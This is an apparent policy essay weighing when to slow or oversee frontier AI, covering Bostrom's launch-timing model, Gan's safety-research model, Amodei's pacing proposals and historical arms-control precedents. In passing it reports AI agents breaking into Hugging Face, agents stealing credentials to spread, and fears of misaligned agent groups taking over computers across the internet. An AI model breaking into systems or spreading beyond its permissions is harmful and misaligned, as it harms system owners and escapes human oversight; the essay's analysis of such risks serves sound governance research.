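A launch doesn't have to happen now or never. Safety research may reduce P, but people die while they wait for it. Bostrom's next model looks for the launch date that gives people the longest expected lives. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly while

P × yearly rate of safety progress > (1 − P) × yearly chance of dying

Suppose P starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But with 40 years of life expected, each person in the model has a 2.5 percent (1/40) chance of dying that year and missing a launch with an 80 percent chance of success. That loss is also 2 points, so waiting has little net benefit, and the best wait in the exact model is about eight months. If P starts at 50 percent, the first year lowers the risk by 5 points while the loss from deaths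 is only 1.25, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress shorten the wait. Starting from 50 percent, the model recommends launching immediately if research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, because waiting achieves so little. If research cuts it by 90 percent a year, 1.7 years is enough. (One entry in the paper's table is wrong. With a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the best wait is 31.4 years instead of 14.3, as a reader of the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found by rebuilding the model.)

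Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts each later year by 3 percent. Life after success may be twice as good. People may also be averse to risk. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, so he makes each extra year worth less than the one before. The table shows the best time to wait when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

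| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after success | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. Discounting future years changes these delays much less than it changes the choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about 32.6 years today, and the 40 years expected without a launch are worth about 18.2. The highest tolerable risk then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent (1 − 18.2/32.6). If life after a successful launch is also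 twice as good, the limit rises to about 72 percent.

Even in the risk-averse version, the launch comes while the risk is still high. If the chance that AI kills everyone starts at 50 percent and progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, the launch comes after 8.4 years, when the chance is still about 21 percent.

The model also overstates how many people die during a short wait. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, but the model uses 2.5 percent. It gets this figure by assuming a constant death rate that leaves the average person 40 years to live, whereas actual death rates are low in youth and high in old age. At 0.8 percent, the best wait for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress rises from eight months to about ten years. This seems to seriously weaken the claim that short waits are best,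 although a low initial risk would still favour launching immediately.

Most of those early deaths are among the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than would be best on average.

### Why Bostrom favours a short, late pause

Safety research may progress faster at some stages than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once a lab has built it but not yet released it widely, researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

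In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for five years after that. An initial risk of 20 percent would fall to about 14 percent in under four months and to 10.5 percent a year later. Another year would lower it by only about half a percentage point. The optimal pause in the model is therefore 1.3 years.

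Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some scenarios in his model, it is even better to speed up early research, to sooner reach the period when safety research achieves most. The argument for pausing late instead of early depends only on when that period comes, not on the death rate. It also requires someone to be able to stop at the right moment. If the leading labs are a few months apart, a lab that pauses for 1.3 years will lose its lead.

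Bostrom is wary of governments imposing the pause. Badly designed rules might add bureaucracy without reducing danger, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive when the pause ended. A strictly enforced global ban would prevent some of these problems but might become permanent, since no country could continue the research. He also suggests that an international body with broad discretion over timing might keep postponing the launch. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

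### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today, so his model gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if everyone died. In a reply to readers of the forum copy, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a wider moral judgement, and he left for later work an analysis that counts future people. He had earlier argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

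Giving future generations a little weight greatly lengthens the time people would wait before launch. One reader asked how long they would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for their descendants. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

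Jan Kulveit, another reader, objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss concern for family. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, so the effects might roughly cancel out. That answer covers only relatives who are already alive. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

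In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a similar complaint and also objects that the paper he is criticizing never mentions consent, which he finds shockingly elitist. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a lab that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree. He also fears that policymakers will treat the paper's results as advice.

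Bostrom's replies on the forum partly answer this. He wrote that a patient makes the final decision but still needs an analysis of the risks, which is the same whoever ought to decide. The paper also states that it does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a lab or a government the right to act on the result. An international body might at least give people outside the leading countries some say.

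Other readers pointed out that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine or specialised AI might slow ageing, and some people might preserve their bodies in the hope that later doctors could revive them. Bostrom agreed that such advances would justify waiting longer, but said that progress on ageing has been slow and very few people choose preservation. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if the yearly chance of dying fell to 1 in 1,400 before launch, the best pause for a 50 percent initial risk would lengthen to 6.3 years. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

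How much medical progress is lost depends on which models oversight slows. If a scheme slows the largest general-purpose models but lets researchers keep using existing and specialised ones to develop drugs, the world loses only the extra progress that the more powerful models would have brought.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes the kind of slowdown that Bostrom's model usually advises against. Axios' *First look* describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 through an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants labs to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. In addition to the long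 delay, the plan would therefore reveal the training methods that labs try hardest to protect.

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the plan would delay it by ten years. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die in that time. Nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could have saved, or how quickly new treatments would have reached them.

The group argues that society needs the time to prevent a loss of control, write laws, avoid concentrations of power and prepare for job losses. Bostrom's model covers only the danger of a launch that kills people, so it may undervalue the extra years. Even so, with the real death rate, the best wait in the model is about ten years if the initial risk is 20 percent and progress is 10 percent a year. If progress is only 1 percent a year, the best wait in the model is zero. The case for 2040 therefore depends heavily on whether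 researchers would use the time well.

The plan also partly addresses Bostrom's point about timing. He expects only moderate progress from safety research on weaker systems, but under this plan researchers would have longer to study each generation of models as it appeared. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### Certain benefits and speculative risks

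Opponents of strict oversight often argue that when governments slow AI down, they give up guaranteed benefits to avoid catastrophes that may never happen. They point out that AI already helps doctors and programmers, and that no AI system has caused a catastrophe.

A delay postpones the benefits of future models, but people keep the benefits they already have unless a government withdraws a model. Some of the future benefits are very uncertain. Next year's models will very likely write better software, but a cure for ageing, on which most of Bostrom's case depends, is about as speculative as extinction. The danger from AI has become less speculative since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that breach was far from a catastrophe.

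Doubting a risk justifies giving it less weight, but not ignoring it. In the earlier hypothetical example, delay costs $250 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, so oversight would offset the cost of delay if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points. Suppose a sceptic gives those who warn of catastrophe only a one in ten chance of being right, but thinks that if they are, oversight would cut the risk by 5 points. The expected cut is then 0.5 points, twice what is needed to offset the cost of delay.

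Supporters of precaution add that some harms, such as extinction, can't be undone, whereas a pause that proves unnecessary can be ended. The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

Bostrom would reply that the people who die during a pause can't recover either. Precaution therefore doesn't automatically settle whether to slow AI down for ten years, since the slowdown could itself cause many deaths. Governments also still have to estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk, because the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. A 30-day review could be cost-effective even if it reduced the risk only slightly, but a delay to 2040 would have to reduce it a lot.

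## Whether to oversee early or wait for evidence

Governments could estimate the effects of oversight better if they waited a few years and watched what AI systems did. But by then more companies, customers and investors would depend on AI, so changing its course would be slower and more expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that governments can steer a technology easily while it is new, but can't foresee the harm it will do until many people rely on it.

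Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma of when to control a technology, and advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. Whether that means acting early or late depends on how large the harms and burdens of each would be.

### A choice over two periods

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can oversee AI labs for the next three years, for the three years after that, or for both. There is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe without oversight is 2 percent in the first period and 10 percent in the second, and oversight halves both. A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and be irreversible. Oversight costs $200 billion per period. By the end of the first period, the government learns whether AI is dangerous.

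In the first period, oversight prevents an expected loss of $100 billion (10 percent of 1 percent of $100 trillion), so it costs $100 billion more than it saves. In the second period, oversight is well worth having if AI is dangerous and a waste of money if not.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never oversee | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Oversee now and continue whatever happens | −$100 billion | $300 billion | $200 billion |
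| Oversee now, stop if AI proves safe | −$100 billion | $480 billion | $380 billion |
| Wait, then oversee only if AI proves dangerous | $0 | $480 billion | $480 billion |

(The sums ignore the small chance that a catastrophe in the first period leaves nothing to protect in the second.)

A government that compared only the first two plans would start now, although waiting is worth more than twice as much. Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. The option to stop after the first period is worth $180 billion, the difference between the second and third plans.

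Fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the choice.

| Change to the example | Oversee now | Wait | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $380 billion | $480 billion | Wait |
| The danger in the first period is 6 percent instead of 2 | $580 billion | $480 billion | Oversee now |
| Oversight costs only $50 billion in the first period | $530 billion | $480 billion | Oversee now |
| The government learns whether AI is dangerous only by overseeing it | $380 billion | $300 billion | Oversee now |
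| Oversight that starts late cuts the risk by a quarter instead of half | $380 billion | $230 billion | Oversee now |
| The same, and the government can't stop oversight once it has started | $200 billion | $230 billion | Wait |

The last two rows correspond to Collingridge's dilemma. If labs become harder to steer, the government should start early, unless the oversight itself is also hard to remove. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about timing, because one worries about entrenched companies and the other about entrenched regulators.

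### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Governments can't always learn about a technology by waiting, because some dangers appear only when people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by waiting and from use. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about which it is, but is more willing to take risks because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

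An invented example shows the conflict. A technology has an 80 percent chance of being beneficial. At full scale, society gains 10 points a year if the technology is beneficial and loses 30 if it is harmful, but the firm bears only a third of that loss. A one-year trial at a fifth of full scale would reveal whether the technology is beneficial or harmful.

| Plan for two years | Expected points for society | Expected points for the firm |
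|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4 | 12 |
| Trial, then full scale if the technology is beneficial | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The firm will skip the trial unless someone stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Here the cap would be a fifth of full scale in the first year, and the regulator would lift it in the second if the trial went well.

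The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how far their interests differ, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst case. They prove that the regulator achieves this by setting the cap at the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator could not have done better. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it sees a reason for caution even though it likes risk more than society does, so society does at least as well as if the firm had followed the cap. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with the best worst case that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

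The model has one firm and no foreign rival, and the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap. The policy with the best worst case also may not be the best on average. The result still favours starting some oversight early, because a regulator that learns nothing about the technology has no basis for adjusting the cap.

### Safety research before or after models grow stronger

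Time gained by slowing down helps most if researchers use it to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when they should do that safety work. Gan's model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, a transition that takes 18 months at full speed. A lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Running a dangerous model adds risk every month, and each advance to a stronger one adds further risk. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of risk for all later models.

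A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk will stay below about 5 percent and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing to safety research, for a total of at least about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

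One policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The lab does only safety research for a year, then develops its models on the original schedule. By then the lab has four times as much computing power, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

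Doing safety research first isn't always best, though. For a short pause, followed by the same development as before, the reduction in cumulative risk per month of pause is

m × A − w

m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of the scenario this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As models get stronger, w rises and A shrinks, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good.

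For pauses of a fixed length, a later one is better only if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra danger during the later pause

Extra protection can come either from stronger models making safety research more productive or from research on early models turning out to be of little use for later ones. Gan tested both possibilities using a 12-month pause that moves computing from capability research to safety research.

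| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then by about 3 points. This is evidence against Bostrom's preference for a late pause, but it isn't conclusive, because safety research on a nearly finished superintelligence might be far more than three times as productive as earlier research.

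The results depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan finds that a lower risk doesn't change the productivity the lab needs, but only because the calculation lowers the ceiling in proportion. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If it removes none, the scenario's rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the lab would spend longer running dangerous models. Governments could therefore learn a lot from measuring the productivity of safety research before they commit to a long slowdown.

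### Whether the cost of waiting multiplies

In the two-period example, late oversight was half as effective as early oversight. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think the difference could be much larger. They argue that when a harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from waiting often multiplies, while the burden of acting early only adds up. The damage from a delay could then be orders of magnitude greater than the burden of early action.

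Their main analogy is a pandemic. If 100 people are infected and cases double every week, a government that waits four weeks for better evidence will face 1,600 cases. Four extra weeks of restrictions cost about four times as much as one extra week. Waiting can also weaken the argument for restrictions, because a lockdown achieves less once the disease is widespread.

The support for this claim is indirect. Kolt and colleagues cite work on the legal response to Covid-19 and studies of how failures spread through networks, such as when power cuts disable the internet and so cause more power cuts. They don't measure how fast any harm from AI spreads. They limit the claim to certain cases and leave identifying those cases to later work.

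Some AI harms would probably multiply. Agents that steal credentials can use them to break into more systems, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass them on. But the harm from a tool that marks exams unfairly grows roughly with the number of exams it marks, and a school can stop using it. The argument for early oversight therefore best fits self-spreading cyberattacks and released weights, and governments should not assume it applies to AI in general.

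The harms of acting early don't always stay small either, because rules can outlast their purpose and go on doing damage for decades. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that strict rules on nuclear power kept it from being competitive and probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

### Why Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now

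In 2023 an open letter called on labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says he thinks this made little sense at the time because researchers would have had no good use for the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

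Amodei also thinks the danger has grown. Since roughly the summer, AI has been helping labs build its successors much faster. He concluded from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

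In Gan's terms, Amodei is saying that safety research has become much more productive as models have improved. In Gan's scenario, a threefold rise in productivity was not enough on its own to justify waiting, but the rise since 2023 may have been larger, and the models of 2023 did little harm while researchers waited. Higher productivity doesn't establish that now is the right time to slow down, though, because researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models, and someone could use the same argument to put off a slowdown every year. The case for slowing down now depends on the growing danger.

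His reply to the 2023 letter also covers only research on models. Governments could have used a pause to recruit inspectors, test ways of verifying limits on computing and begin talks with China, none of which required a stronger model.

Amodei's position changed quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. At the time he wanted mandatory testing, with tougher rules later if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Three months later he was calling for a slowdown. A government that had adopted his June plan would have had only three months to prepare the tougher rules.

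The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

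The first step is the quickest and the easiest to undo. The third will probably take longest, which is a reason to start it early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei welcomed steps the White House had taken to set up an incident hotline with China.

The AI Futures Project thinks the plan relies too little on the third step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He and the group disagree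 mainly about whether safety researchers need a year or two or much longer, and the time needed is close to the quantity that is unknown in Gan's model.

### The speed limits proposed in November

The November essay proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and two limits on speed. Under the first, a lab would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Under the second, regulators would block a model that reached certain capability thresholds if safety and security hadn't improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

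The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The company can use a new model for safety and security work during those 14 days, and Amodei said it might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January.

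In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He imagines six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Waits of 14 days would delay the last one by at most 84 days, and probably less, because older models could continue the research. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei said researchers need. By Amodei's own reasoning, Anthropic's wait is far too short, though a lab that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead.

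A waiting period also differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit because it controls when a lab may use a new model for research but doesn't limit the size of the next advance. The capability thresholds are closer to the speed limit, because a regulator could hold or raise them as evidence arrived. Gan studied a similar delay, in which labs had to do their research with models 21 months old. Its effect on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, depending on the assumptions about safety research.

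Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that labs promise not to advance faster than they judge safe, unless keeping the promise would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Such a voluntary limit could also fail because several labs could each believe the others were less cautious, and then none would slow down. An outside overseer with access to all the labs could judge whether the exception applied.

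In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has worked out what "pacing" would involve. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a good one first. Designing the rules early is therefore useful even to people who hope never to need them.

### Building powers before using them

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build up their knowledge and powers now and mostly leave restrictions for later. They call this radical optionality. They think that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will eventually have to regulate it. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

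They recommend reports to government, published safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and sharing of test results with allies. They also want flexible rules, including some that take effect only if a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 illustrates why definitions may need updating. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another law to change the threshold.

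Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now because governments predict technology badly and find rules hard to remove. For example, the United States regulated home taping of music in 1992, but personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. They also think a treaty banning frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future.

In the two-period example, the plan keeps the burden of oversight low in the first period, makes oversight more effective in the second, and gives the government information it might not get by waiting. All three effects favour starting now, so even many people who doubt that AI is dangerous would have reason to support the plan.

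They somewhat understate the costs of early oversight. They describe the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule as about five companies sending one email every few months, far less work than the department estimated. Their advice that governments spend almost without limit is a more serious problem, because money can't quickly relieve the shortage of experienced evaluators.

The plan also doesn't settle when to move from preparing to restricting. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules could become necessary if AI started to pose dire risks to public safety. They published in April, before the Hugging Face breach, and it is debatable whether the breach met that condition. Governments would have less to argue about afterwards if they agreed in advance on a trigger, such as a second breach of that kind.

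Waiting to restrict AI labs can also remove options. Ortutay reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, the largest initial public offering on record. Any rule that delays its models now affects many more shareholders, who have a reason to oppose it.

### Which forms of oversight are easy to undo

A government can repeal almost any rule, but it can't always reverse the consequences.

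| Form of oversight | How to end it | What nobody gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Repeal the duty | Staff time |
| Outside tests | End the contracts | Staff time, and anything the testers leaked |
| Embedded evaluators | Withdraw them | Secrets they have learned |
| Short reviews before release | Stop requiring them | Some weeks of each reviewed model's benefits |
| Inspections by a rival state | Leave the agreement | Everything the rival has learned, and some trust |
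| Long halt to large training runs | Lift the halt | Years of benefits, research teams that have broken up, and perhaps a lead over countries that carried on |

Reports and tests are the easiest measures to reverse, followed by short reviews. Inspections by a rival may delay a lab very little, but they are among the hardest to reverse because the rival keeps what it has learned. A halt can be easier to reverse than such inspections, at least in its first months. Governments that want to be able to reverse a measure should therefore consider what it discloses as well as how much it restricts.

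A measure that is easy to undo may be dropped even if it is useful. The Biden administration proposed the reporting rule under an executive order on AI, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order. A possible compromise is for the rule to expire after three or five years unless legislators renew it, so that a brief shift in political opinion wouldn't end it.

### The Baruch Plan

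In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, before any other country had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no state could veto a violator's punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

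The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The case shows that an early offer can fail if it leaves the leader ahead while the other side accepts inspection. During the transition, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors while the United States kept its bombs and knowledge. A proposal for AI that required Chinese labs to admit inspectors while American labs kept their lead would probably meet the same objection.

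The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that acting early doesn't work. The plan was early only in that no rival had the bomb yet. The United States had already destroyed two cities with it, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one in August 1945, so both governments had positions to defend. Historians also disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any terms.

Waiting did not make control easier either. By the time governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let all five keep them. The treaty probably helped limit the number of nuclear states, but abolishing the weapons, as Baruch had proposed, was no longer an option.

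### The Group of Scientific Experts

Underground nuclear tests remained legal after 1963 because countries disagreed over inspections. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could detect such tests together. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. They designed a shared network of seismic stations and tried it out in three large experiments, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mostly exchanged simple measurements, such as when a tremor reached a station. Later they exchanged the full recordings as well.

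Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994 and finished in 1996, with a monitoring system that built on the group's work. They could move that fast partly because they didn't have to start by arguing about what seismometers could detect. The group had cost little, and it helped governments prepare for a ban without requiring participants to accept one.

The group's work was only one cause of the treaty, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. Had the Cold War continued, the experts might have gone on experimenting for years. While the group worked, the nuclear powers carried out hundreds more tests. The treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared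 tests.

The experts also had something easier to monitor than AI. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country without revealing much else about it, whereas records from a data centre can expose a lab's methods. The physics of underground explosions did not change between 1976 and 1996, but a method for detecting large training runs may stop working as soon as labs change how they train.
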